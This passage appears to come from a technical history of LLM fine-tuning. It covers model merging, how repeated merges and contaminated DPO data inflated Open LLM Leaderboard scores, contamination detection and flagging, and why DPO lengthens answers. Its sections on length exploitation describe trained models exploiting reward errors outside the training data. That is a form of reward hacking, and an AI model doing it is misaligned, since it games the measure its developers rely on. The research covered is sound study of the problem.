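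SLERP combines only two models at a time. TIES and DARE can combine more. They subtract the shared pretrained model's weights from each fine-tuned model's weights and merge the differences, which are the changes made by fine-tuning. According to *Extend Model Merging from Fine-Tuned to Pre-Trained Large Language Models* (2024), TIES discards the smallest changes and then merges only those with a consistent sign, which is the sign with the larger total. If three models changed one weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, a plain average would be +0.1, but TIES would average only the two positive changes and get +0.3. DARE discards changes at random and scales up the rest. If it discards 90% of them, it multiplies the remaining 10% by ten. People often combined the two methods, using DARE to discard changes at random and then TIES to select the sign.

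*Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes the free library that most people used for merging. The library runs on ordinary processors with limited memory, and the paper reports that people have used it to make thousands of merged models. A hobbyist could merge two models on a home computer and submit the result, and Hugging Face would pay for the evaluation.

Merging two models can produce one that scores slightly higher than either parent. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of SOLAR that averaged 70.03 and 70.88 on the six tests. The plain average of their weights scored 71.11, and its GSM8K score of 66.57 was also higher than either parent's. A later merge of two DPO-tuned versions, which scored 73.73 and 73.28, reached 74.00. These gains over the better parent are only 0.2 to 0.3 points, and Kim and colleagues tried several merges and kept a good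 one.

### Merging the winners again

The leaderboard led people to merge models repeatedly. Someone would merge two models from the top of the table, sometimes run a short round of DPO on the result, and submit it. If it ranked higher than the two originals, someone else would use it in another merge. By then, DPO was nearly as cheap as merging. MistralTrix-v1, a merge tuned on Intel's free Orca set of 12,900 preference pairs, took about an hour to tune on one rented GPU. Its creator described himself as an amateur who was "just messing around".

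Developers who fine-tuned models from scratch resented this. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, ajibawa-2023 complained that soon after someone did the work of a full fine-tune, others merged the resulting model and took the top places. Another user in the same discussion described inexperienced contributors releasing versions 1, 2 and 3 within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point.

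Such a search raises the top score even when no model improves. Suppose 100 people each submit a merge, and every merge would average 70.0 on an endless supply of new questions. The leaderboard's fixed set of questions happens to suit some merges slightly better than others, so assume their scores are normally distributed around 70.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring merge is expected to score about 71.25. The extra 1.25 points are due entirely to luck, and the merge would average 70.0 on new questions.

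Because the leaderboard kept the same questions, models merged from a lucky winner could inherit some of its luck. If they keep half of the winner's lead and their scores again scatter by 0.5 points, they average about 70.6, and the best of the next 100 should reach 71.9. The best of a third round should reach 72.2, and later rounds level off near 72.5. If merging preserved the whole lead, every round would add another 1.25 points. The figure of one half is invented, and real merges of related models are not independent draws, but the example shows how a community can fit its models to a test without anyone training on the questions.

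Maxime Labonne, who wrote popular tutorials on merging, automated the procedure with a program called automerger. It picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them by SLERP or by DARE with TIES. In *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, kosti compared 110 of the resulting models on another set of tests and found no consistent difference between the two methods. Merges with higher TruthfulQA scores tended to do worse on the other tests, which suggests that TruthfulQA did not track general quality among these models.

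In March 2024, Park and colleagues counted nine DPO models among the leaderboard's top ten. The cycle had been running for at least three months by then. They counted any model with DPO somewhere in its training pipeline. Almost any merge of top scorers would qualify, because the models it was built from had gone through DPO, often several times and on the same few datasets. The count therefore shows how widely people used DPO, but not how much of the models' scores came from DPO rather than from selection and contaminated data.

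### TruthfulQA prompts in the preference data

In December 2023 a user called HDiffusion opened discussion 474 on the leaderboard's forum, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. HDiffusion pointed out that both datasets contained prompts from TruthfulQA. Nectar is a set of ranked answers from a group at Berkeley, and like UltraFeedback it was a common source of DPO pairs. Anyone could check the claim about Nectar, since it labels each prompt with its source. Another forum discussion had already raised the problem with UltraFeedback, and the Tülu 2 team had left TruthfulQA out of its comparisons because of it.

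DPO on these prompts is an unusually direct way to raise a TruthfulQA score. The leaderboard gave each model a question with several true and several false answers, and the score was the true answers' share of the total probability the model assigned to all of them. For example, mood and temperature play a large part in why chameleons change colour, but a common misconception is that they do it to match their background. If a model gives the false answers to this question a total probability of 0.03 and the true ones 0.02, it scores 40 percent. Suppose the model is then trained on a preference pair for the same question, in which the preferred answer is accurate and the dispreferred one repeats the misconception. If this makes the true answers three times as likely relative to the false ones, the score rises to 67 percent. The model need not have seen the test's answer options, because the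 preference pair teaches it to favour the accurate explanation over the misconception.

HDiffusion checked the top 20 and listed the models that traced back to either dataset, most of which belonged to one family. The dates in the table below come from the model pages and from copies kept by the hosting company Featherless: *v1olet marcoroni go bruins merge 7B* (2023), *LeoScorpius 7B* (2023) and *go bruins v2.1.1* (2023).

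| Model | Made from | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, itself a merge | DPO on Orca pairs, UltraFeedback and Nectar |
| v1olet_marcoroni-go-bruins-merge-7B (11 December) | Marcoroni-7B-v3 and go-bruins-v2 | SLERP |
| LeoScorpius-7B (12 December) | Rabbit-7B-v2-DPO-Chat and the 11 December merge | SLERP |
| LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO (by 14 December) | LeoScorpius-7B | DPO on Nectar |
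| trinity-v1 (14 December) | LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO and GreenNodeLM-7B-v1olet | SLERP |
| go-bruins-v2.1.1 (14 December) | trinity-v1 | DPO on Orca pairs |
| GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B | go-bruins-v2.1.1 and others | merge |

Three rounds of merging and two of DPO took place within about four days. The merge of 11 December ranked first among 7B models, and by 14 December LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO held that position. TruthfulQA prompts entered the training of this family of models at least twice, through Marcoroni-7B-v3 and again when viethq188 ran DPO on Nectar. The Nectar run raised LeoScorpius's TruthfulQA score from 63.95 to 68.83. After that, new models could inherit the contamination without being tuned on a contaminated dataset. Go-bruins-v2.1.1 was tuned only on Orca pairs, but it started from weights already shaped by training on TruthfulQA prompts.

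Later branches were harder to follow. kno10, in *[FLAG] CultriX/MistralTrix-v1*, traced MistralTrix-v1 back through five other models to Nectar. One step was uncertain, because MistralTrix's parent was merged from a model called quantum-v0.01, while the documented descendant of go-bruins was quantum-dpo-v0.1. Both models merged into that parent had flags linking to discussion 474, but a text search there found neither name. Hugging Face suspected a wrong link or an edited comment and asked the makers of quantum about their data.

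### What the contamination test could detect

Hugging Face used an unfinished tool to test the models on HDiffusion's list and reported that they were contaminated, at least on TruthfulQA. Another user then ran a public tool to check trinity-v1 for GSM8K contamination and got a result of 0.95.

Tests of this kind work because a model usually gives a higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar new text. Some questions are worded so ordinarily that any model would give them a high probability, so the tool compares the tested model with a second one, preferably the model it was derived from. (The tool's users call this second model the reference model, but it is unrelated to the frozen copy used in DPO.) If the tested model gives a question's exact wording a much higher probability than the comparison suggests it should, the tool counts the question as probably seen. The result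 is the share of questions counted this way. For trinity-v1, compared with the pretrained Mistral 7B, it was 95 percent of the GSM8K questions.

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) give 0.85 as the recommended threshold for Weijia Shi's contamination test, the only older method they considered usable in practice. The others need a separate threshold for each model and benchmark, which can be set only with questions known to be clean. But when Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated models, Shi's test detected far fewer of them than their own method did. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs* (2024) reports worse results for pretraining data. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, tests based on token probabilities scored between 44 and 53 at distinguishing training text from other text, where 50 is chance. Contamination during fine-tuning should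 be easier to detect, since the datasets are small and models often train on them several times. Still, a score of 0.95 on Shi's test is a reason to check the training data but does not prove contamination on its own.

One possible source of GSM8K contamination was MetaMath, a set of rephrased mathematics problems. Several models in the family descended from MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, which had MetaMath in its ancestry. A Hugging Face employee assumed that Marcoroni-7B-v3 was clean, but noted that it could be contaminated if its makers had trained it on a variant of MetaMath. Rephrased test questions are also hard to detect by searching the training data. LMSYS (2023), the group behind Chatbot Arena, trained a 13B model on reworded test questions and raised its MMLU score to 85.9, above every model in the table at the start of this section. The usual searches, for shared word sequences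 or similar meaning, failed to identify the reworded questions.

The evidence of contamination was much stronger for TruthfulQA, because it did not depend on probabilities. The benchmark's prompts were in datasets that the models' makers had named on their pages. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that search the training data from methods that examine the model's output. The leaderboard's maintainers had both kinds of evidence for LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, but for many other models they had only a suspicious score.

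Dekoninck and colleagues approached the problem from the other end and measured how far a score fails to carry over to similar questions. Their method, ConStat, tests a model on a benchmark $D$ and on a comparison set, such as the same questions reworded or new ones of the same type. Twenty models from reputable developers take both, which shows what score on $D$ usually goes with a given score on the comparison set. The estimated inflation is

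$$\hat\delta = S_D(M) - H\big(S_{\mathrm{ref}}(M)\big)$$

where $S_D(M)$ and $S_{\mathrm{ref}}(M)$ are the model's scores on the benchmark and the comparison set, and $H$ converts the second into the score one would expect on the first. In their illustration, a model gets 60 percent on the comparison set, which corresponds to 37 percent on the benchmark. It actually scores 72 percent there, so the inflation is 35 points.

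ConStat detects inflation from any source, including the selection of models by their benchmark scores, as in the 100-merge example. In the controlled trial, it detected 98 percent of the models trained on the questions or rewordings of them, while the best rival method detected 71 percent. Dekoninck and colleagues then applied it to the three models at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024 and found inflated scores for all three. They also found inflation in the pretrained Mistral 7B, from which the December family came, and in larger models such as Yi 34B and Llama 3 70B, so the larger models' scores were not a reliable basis for comparison either. A test that uses Mistral 7B for comparison may also miss contamination already present in Mistral 7B.

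### SOLAR and Smaug

HDiffusion initially listed SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct because Upstage, the South Korean company that made it, had trained it on UltraFeedback. Another note in the discussion cleared the model because Upstage had used a version of the dataset from which the Allen Institute for AI had removed the TruthfulQA prompts. HDiffusion's entry for a model fine-tuned from SOLAR got the same correction.

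Kim and colleagues at Upstage had also filtered their instruction data for overlap with the benchmarks, and they started from problems in the MATH dataset to avoid using GSM8K. They built the model from two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B, removing the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, then stacking the rest into a 48-layer model. They continued its pretraining because stacking alone had worsened its performance.

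In their trials, DPO on the cleaned UltraFeedback, which had no TruthfulQA prompts, raised an SFT model's average leaderboard score by three points. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 57.93 to 72.04, which accounted for 2.4 of those points. ARC rose from 65.87 to 71.42 and HellaSwag from 85.55 to 88.49, while MMLU gained less than a point and GSM8K fell from 64.14 to 58.83. *sDPO* (2024), which describes the variant of DPO that Upstage used for the final model, reports a similar TruthfulQA score of 72.45, again with the cleaned data. It also reports further gains on a test of written answers that correlates well with Chatbot Arena ratings.

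So a 14-point jump on TruthfulQA does not prove that a model trained on the test. A likely explanation is that GPT-4 gives higher ratings to accurate, careful answers, and a model trained on those ratings learns to prefer careful statements even on questions outside its training data. Removing the exact prompts might also have left similar ones in the data, which the LMSYS experiment shows can happen. Either way, SOLAR ranked above Qwen 72B despite scoring 11 points lower on MMLU, so its average was not a good guide to general ability, even though its record was clean.

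The American company Abacus.AI released Smaug-72B in early 2024, and it also reached the top of the leaderboard. It descended from Qwen 72B, which already averaged 73.60 without any tuning, so its high score was far less surprising than those of the small Mistral merges. Its developers used a modified form of DPO. Any claim that it was contaminated would need separate evidence, because it does not share the Mistral merges' ancestry.

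### Flagging, and what escaped it

Hugging Face responded to discussion 474 by flagging the affected models. A flagged model stayed on the website but disappeared from the leaderboard's default view. Maintainers kept a hand-written list that linked each flagged model to the discussion justifying its flag. Habib added MistralTrix's parent to the list in *flag model*. The maintainers refused to let users' reports trigger flags automatically, because people could then flag a competitor's model. They explained this to CoreyMorris, a user who wanted to process the list with a program.

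Users asked why Hugging Face did not test every model for contamination. The test needs the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text, and the leaderboard had not saved them, so testing thousands of models meant running them all again. The test also needs a suitable comparison model, which means knowing where a model came from, and many uploaders gave hardly any description. Hugging Face started requiring a model page and a licence, but had no good way to make uploaders name parent models or training data. It asked users to test suspicious models themselves and report the results. Staff later told TNTOutburst, in *Any updates on redesigning the leaderboard*, that they were stretched thin and had put the contamination work on hold to release a software package.

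In *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3*, users accused Marcoroni-7B-v3's makers of training it on test data. Their main evidence was that the model scored five points higher than its parent on TruthfulQA, which one user thought impossible because the parent's ancestors had already been through DPO. The makers replied that they had used only parts of three popular datasets: Orca pairs, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Hugging Face declined to flag the model without more proof, although the makers' reply had named both of the datasets in discussion 474.

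The same thread shows how unreliable informal evidence could be. Marcoroni-7B-v3 scored 57 on a user's private test, against 61 for its parent, and the user took this as a sign that its leaderboard gains had come with a loss of real ability. But the makers had at first uploaded faulty weights, and the user later found that the corrected version did much better.

The makers later removed the model from Hugging Face, which did not usually flag deleted models, so it was never flagged, and models derived from it remained. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, rishiraj described how others had used it for merge after merge and warned that honest work was getting lost among the results. Commenters in the discussion traced it into Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B, two of Labonne's models that many people were building on. Labonne wrote that all such models should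 be flagged, including his own, and that he was embarrassed to have unknowingly spread contaminated models. He had begun to rebuild his merges from cleaner models.

Hugging Face later hid all merges by default, whether or not they had been flagged. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 protested that this put merges in the same category as flagged and deleted models, and that several of his own had reached first place without anyone seeing them. The company replied that it was almost impossible to trace a merge's history because people were by then merging merges of merges of deleted models. It added that after a few rounds of merging and tuning, high scores often did not carry over to actual use. The filter relied on a voluntary "merge" tag, however, so it could miss merges whose uploaders had not tagged them.

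### Accident, experiment and intent

Most of the people involved seem to have contaminated their models by accident. They had merged the highest-scoring models and used a popular dataset for DPO, and neither came with a warning. MistralTrix's author didn't know that the models it was built from might be contaminated, and agreed that it should be flagged if they were. The Zephyr team at Hugging Face had also trained on UltraFeedback, months before the leaderboard's maintainers flagged any model for using it. Users accused some uploaders of cheating deliberately to gain a fraction of a point, but in these discussions they cited suspicious scores as evidence, never a record of what an uploader had done.

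In the clearest case of intentional contamination, a researcher at the Berlin University of the Arts published *UDKai_Garrulus* in January 2024 and stated on the model's page that it was "intentionally contaminated". He had taken one of Labonne's 7B merges and trained it with DPO for two epochs on lightly modified WinoGrande questions, which took a few minutes. Its leaderboard average was above 75, by his account a first for a 7B model.

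Hromada (2024) was less interested in the WinoGrande score than in the other five. *Turdus* compares a milder version, given one epoch of the same training, with its parent on those five tests. ARC rose from 71.42 to 73.38, HellaSwag from 87.59 to 88.56 and TruthfulQA from 65.64 to 67.11. MMLU fell slightly, from 64.84 to 64.52, and GSM8K fell from 70.74 to 67.70. The five-test average rose by 0.2 points. Hromada asked readers to consider this before flagging the model, and suggested that practice on WinoGrande's common-sense puzzles might have improved its reasoning more generally.

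That is possible, but the evidence is weak. A gain of 0.2 points is smaller than the variation expected among equally good models, and the three-point loss on GSM8K is larger than any of the gains. The parent model also descended from Marcoroni-7B-v3, so its TruthfulQA score was suspect before the experiment began.

Despite Hromada's openness, people merged Turdus and Garrulus into their own models, and MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every 7B model then ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared contaminated. Hugging Face flagged the models he had listed. Whether the points had come from an experiment, an accident or cheating made no difference to someone reading the leaderboard and mattered only for deciding whom to blame.

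### "Still the best for chat"

Some users of the flagged models saw no problem with them. One used local models for conversation in fantasy games and had tried many with up to 30 billion parameters. He wrote in HDiffusion's discussion that go-bruins-v2.1.1 was the best he had found for this, and that the new 7B models did better than the 20B models he knew. Another user praised go-bruins' grasp of humour and of the emotions behind a message, and thought it was sad for the leaderboard to hide it.

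Hugging Face answered that contamination need not matter to them. A GSM8K score is supposed to measure mathematical ability, and it no longer does once a model has seen the answers, but someone who wants dialogue for a fantasy game may not care about mathematics. A flag therefore cast doubt on a model's score but left open whether the model was any good.

A user called Phil337, who tested many of these models privately, fell between the two camps. He liked trinity-v1 and kept using it after it was flagged. He guessed that go-bruins deserved an average of around 66 instead of 75, which would still be very good for a 7B model. He also found the merges more balanced than Zephyr and other fine-tunes, each of which failed badly at something. But Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct answered most of his hard questions correctly, while every Mistral 7B model, including go-bruins, got nearly all of them wrong.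 He kept his questions secret and relied partly on his own judgment, so nobody could check the figure of 66. His results are consistent with the MMLU scores, though, where trinity-v1 was six points behind Mixtral and level with LeoScorpius.

One developer of highly ranked 7B models objected that if Hugging Face applied its rule consistently, it would have to flag the top 50 models of that size because of GSM8K, including many that had really improved. He wanted the company to replace the test instead of flagging the models. Labonne, who supported flagging, agreed that GSM8K and TruthfulQA were poor benchmarks, and thought the current merges seemed better than the uncontaminated models. Hugging Face replaced the tests in June 2024 and gave contamination as one reason.

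## March 2024: why DPO makes answers longer

Flagging models and hiding merges could help a leaderboard with fixed questions, but did not address the doubts about AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The larger Tülu 2 models had written about 40 percent more after DPO, and nobody had explained why. In March 2024, Park and colleagues at Stanford University published the first study of length in DPO. Three of its four authors had also worked on the original DPO paper.

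### Four more tokens in the data, twice the length in the answers

The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two public human preference datasets. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH) contains conversations with an assistant, and Reddit TL;DR contains forum posts with short summaries. They ran DPO on each dataset with $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, then sampled 256 answers from each trained model.

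Raters for both datasets only slightly preferred longer answers. On HH, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the dispreferred ones 75.7, a small gap given a standard deviation of about 74. On TL;DR, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The DPO models still wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of $\beta$ produced longer answers. Park and colleagues use the term "length exploitation" for growth in length beyond what the preference data would suggest.

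The effect of $\beta$ follows from the formula behind DPO, in which the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for an answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, and raters pick the longer one 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their rewards differ by 0.2. Dividing by a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives 2, so the best model makes the longer answer $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the shorter one and produces it 88 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.5 the figure is 60 percent, and with $\beta$ at 0.05 it is 98 percent. A slight preference for length in the labels can therefore become a strong one in the model, although training usually stops well short of this optimum and real answers differ in more than length.

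In an example from the paper's appendix, someone who wants to move couches and beds in a rented U-Haul truck asks whether anyone can drive one. The SFT model answered "No." The DPO model wrote more than a hundred words. It recommended a driver's manual for around $60 and added that there is "less plastic packaging in the world".

### The implicit reward on new text

Singhal and colleagues had traced the growth in answer length under RLHF largely to reward models that scored longer text higher. DPO does not use a separate reward model, so their explanation does not directly apply to it.

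Park and colleagues computed DPO's implicit reward for the answers in the datasets and for answers that the trained models had written. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the datasets, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variance on the models' own answers. They concluded that DPO, like RLHF, exploits errors in its reward outside the training data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from some of the same researchers, explains that the loss leaves room for such errors because it depends only on the gaps between answers in the dataset. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers. Two raters disagree about which of the first two is better, and the third never appears in the data. The DPO loss is lowest when the model favours neither of the first two over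 the other. The model can achieve this by giving each of them half the probability, or by giving all the probability to the third. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair, small networks trained with DPO moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, while both sequences in it became less likely.

Probability can therefore drift to answers that nobody rated. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that these answers are long because a model with limited capacity relies on simple features, such as length. On TL;DR, the implicit reward of a 1B model tracked length far more closely than those of 2.8B and 6.9B models. The implicit reward also tracked length more closely when a high $\beta$ kept the model near its starting point. This is compatible with the shorter answers that Park and colleagues got from a high $\beta$, because a model held near its starting point changes less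 overall, even though length can account for a larger share of the change.

These correlations are partly arithmetic, because the implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token. On the trained model's own text, the expected log-ratio cannot be negative, since the model tends to pick tokens to which it now gives more probability than the reference model does. If the average is 0.03 per token, the sum is 12 for a 400-token answer and 3 for a 100-token answer. Some correlation with length would therefore appear even in a model with no preference for long answers. This makes the doubling of answer length firmer evidence of exploitation than the 30 to 46 percent.

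### A penalty on length

The remedy that Park and colleagues propose, length-regularized DPO or R-DPO, starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts a charge for every token:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $\alpha$ is the charge per token. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before, with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$. The best model is

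$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\right)$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

$Z(x)$ again cancels in the comparison of two answers, but the length term stays. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)\right]$$

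The penalty term has a plus sign because it represents the part of the rater's choice that length already accounts for. If the preferred answer is longer, the term lowers the loss before the model has changed, which leaves the model less to learn from that pair.

A pair's weight in the update is one minus the modelled probability that the rater picks the preferred answer. In ordinary DPO, the logit (the number inside $\sigma$) is zero at the start of training, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a preferred answer that is 50 tokens longer than its rival adds 0.5 to the logit, which lowers the pair's weight to 0.38. If the preferred answer is instead 50 tokens shorter, the logit falls by 0.5 and the weight rises to 0.62, about 1.6 times the weight of the first pair.

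Small values of $\alpha$ can have large effects, because the best model depends on $\alpha$ divided by $\beta$. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 and $\beta$ at 0.1, each additional token makes an answer about 10 percent less likely than it would be without the penalty. An additional 50 tokens make it nearly 150 times less likely.

The penalized models still wrote slightly more than the SFT model but stayed much closer to its length. One of them answered the U-Haul question in two sentences, saying that renters need a driving licence and 2.5 years of experience, a requirement it seems to have made up. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the datasets. The penalty raised win rates a little on HH and lowered them a little on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so similar win rates with much shorter answers are a good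 result.

The gain was clearer at matched length. Penalized models with a low $\beta$ wrote about as much as ordinary DPO models with $\beta$ at 0.5, and their win rates were almost 20 points higher on HH and almost 15 points higher on TL;DR. However, these models differ in $\beta$ as well as in $\alpha$. A high $\beta$ keeps answers short by limiting all the changes DPO makes to the model, while the penalty mainly limits length. The penalized models, with their lower $\beta$, had therefore moved further from the reference model and had more opportunity to learn from the preferences.

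Length may also explain why DPO stops improving so early. In the original DPO paper, the method reached its best performance on HH within a few hundred training steps. Park and colleagues followed two runs on HH through two epochs, one with ordinary DPO and one with a length penalty. Ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of the first epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. With more training, its answers grew longer and its KL divergence from the reference model increased, but its win rate did not rise. The penalized run improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than the ordinary run, answers about half as long and less than 40 percent of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly learns the length that the judge favours and then fails to learn subtler qualities.

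The leaderboard models were trained on data other than HH and TL;DR. In a small test on UltraFeedback with Phi-2, a Microsoft model of 2.7 billion parameters, DPO made MT-Bench answers only 9 percent longer than the SFT model's, and the penalty reduced this to 7 percent. The scores were practically equal, at 6.48 without the penalty and 6.50 with it. So how much DPO lengthens answers depends heavily on the data and the starting model.

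The penalty also does not prevent other forms of over-optimization. As Rafailov and colleagues let the 2.8B Pythia model move further from its starting point on TL;DR, its win rate rose and then fell, with or without the penalty. The penalty may have made the decline worse.

### The sum over tokens

Park and colleagues trace the problem to a slight length bias in the data, which the implicit reward magnifies on new text. A rival account puts part of the blame on the loss itself. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, start from the fact that an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens:

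$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^t \mid x,\, y^{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^t \mid x,\, y^{<t})}$$

DPO's implicit reward sums a log-ratio over every token, so the reward gap between two answers depends on their lengths as well as their quality. For example, the log-ratio might average 0.03 per token in preferred answers and 0.01 in dispreferred ones. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the other has 100, the gap (before multiplying by $\beta$) is 6 − 1 = 5. If the lengths are swapped, it is 3 − 2 = 1. The per-token averages are the same in both cases, but the gap is five times as large when the preferred answer is the longer one.

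Their method, SamPO, counts the tokens in the shorter answer, draws that many at random from each answer, and sums only those. In the example, it would use 100 tokens from each answer and get a gap of about 2 in both cases. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging, which made answers even shorter but gave lower scores. They argue that averaging hides the variation between tokens.

To show the effect, they took two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback. The preferred answer was always the longer one in the "long" subset and always the shorter one in the "short" subset. They trained the 13B Tülu 2 SFT model on each subset and tested the results on five benchmarks with fixed answers or automatic checks. The model averaged 49.7 before preference training, 51.0 after DPO on the long subset, and 40.6 after DPO on the short one. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions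 such as a word limit, DPO on the short subset cut the score from 37 to 6. Training with SamPO instead gave averages of 50.8 for the long subset and 49.7 for the short one.

This is weaker evidence against the loss than it seems, because length predicts the label perfectly within each subset, so a model could learn to favour long or short answers from the labels alone. SamPO's recovery on the short subset is stronger evidence, because counting an equal number of tokens prevented the collapse without any change to the labels.

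The direction of the effect is also less certain than Lu and colleagues suggest. They say that DPO gives too much credit to long preferred answers, and the example above fits this because both log-ratios are positive. But DPO often makes both answers less likely. If the average log-ratios are −0.01 for preferred answers and −0.03 for dispreferred ones, the gap is 1 when the preferred answer is the longer one and 5 when it is the shorter one, so DPO gives too much credit to short preferred answers instead. A larger gap also reduces a pair's weight in the update, which weakens the claim that overestimated pairs dominate training. Summing over tokens does consistently make long answers produce larger updates than short ones, because each update contains a term for every token.

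### Averages in place of sums

SimPO, another method from 2024, builds the average into the loss. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and use the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

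The constant $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other's.

Training without a reference model requires some form of length normalization. If a model gives each token an average log-probability of −1, a 200-token answer totals −200 and a 100-token answer totals −100. Without normalization, a preferred answer of 200 tokens would start 100 below a rejected answer of 100 tokens, and training would have to inflate the probabilities of long text to make up the difference. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the model produced long, repetitive text.

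DPO avoids most of this problem because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which falls with length in the same way. Meng and colleagues measured the correlation between length and average log-probability on held-out answers. It was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, which was close to the SFT model.

Despite these correlations, models trained with SimPO gave shorter answers than models trained with DPO in only one of four set-ups. In the other three their answers were longer, by up to 26 percent on AlpacaEval's instructions. SimPO models later got high length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval, but those scores depend on more than brevity.

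On HH, by contrast, the same loss made answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO, its answers averaged 15 tokens, against 250 for DPO. Where the dataset's preferred answer was an offer to send some links, the SimPO model replied only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred these short answers to the SFT model's in 79 percent of cases, so it does not always favor longer answers. On TL;DR, where an answer needs enough content to summarize a post, SimPO's win rate was only 33 percent.

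### The remedies in 2026

DPO still makes answers longer with newer models and human ratings. In *BA-DPO* (September 2026), Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi tested DPO on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged pairs of answers, with four people judging each pair. One answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other in 59 percent of the judgments, and the longer one won 73 percent of those. Plain DPO lengthened the average answer by 96 tokens for a 0.5B Qwen model, 68 for Llama 3.1 8B and 82 for Mistral 7B, increases of 22 to 33 percent.

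Their own method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), puts a correction in the same place as Park and colleagues' penalty but learns its size during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BA\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u + \theta d)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the ordinary DPO logit, $\theta$ is the estimated bias, and $d$ is 1 if the preferred answer is markedly longer, −1 if it is markedly shorter and 0 otherwise. On the 0.5B model, $\theta$ settled near 0.8. With $\theta$ at 0.8 and $u$ at 0, a pair gets a weight of 0.31 if the preferred answer is markedly longer and 0.69 if it is markedly shorter. A variant that estimates a separate bias for each rater gives almost the same result.

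The table gives average answer lengths in tokens from this study and from the SamPO paper. A dash means the paper has no such run or does not list the length.

| Model and preference data | Source | Before DPO | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | Lu and colleagues | 262 | 372 | 250 | 339 | 336 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | Lu and colleagues | 421 | 422 | 377 | 375 | 375 |
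| Pythia 2.8B, HH | Lu and colleagues | – | 250 | 246 | 113 | 15 |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | Lu and colleagues | – | 54 | 47 | 70 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, MultiPref | Ferrara and colleagues | 289 | 385 | 311 | 421 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiPref | Ferrara and colleagues | 310 | 378 | 317 | 383 | – |

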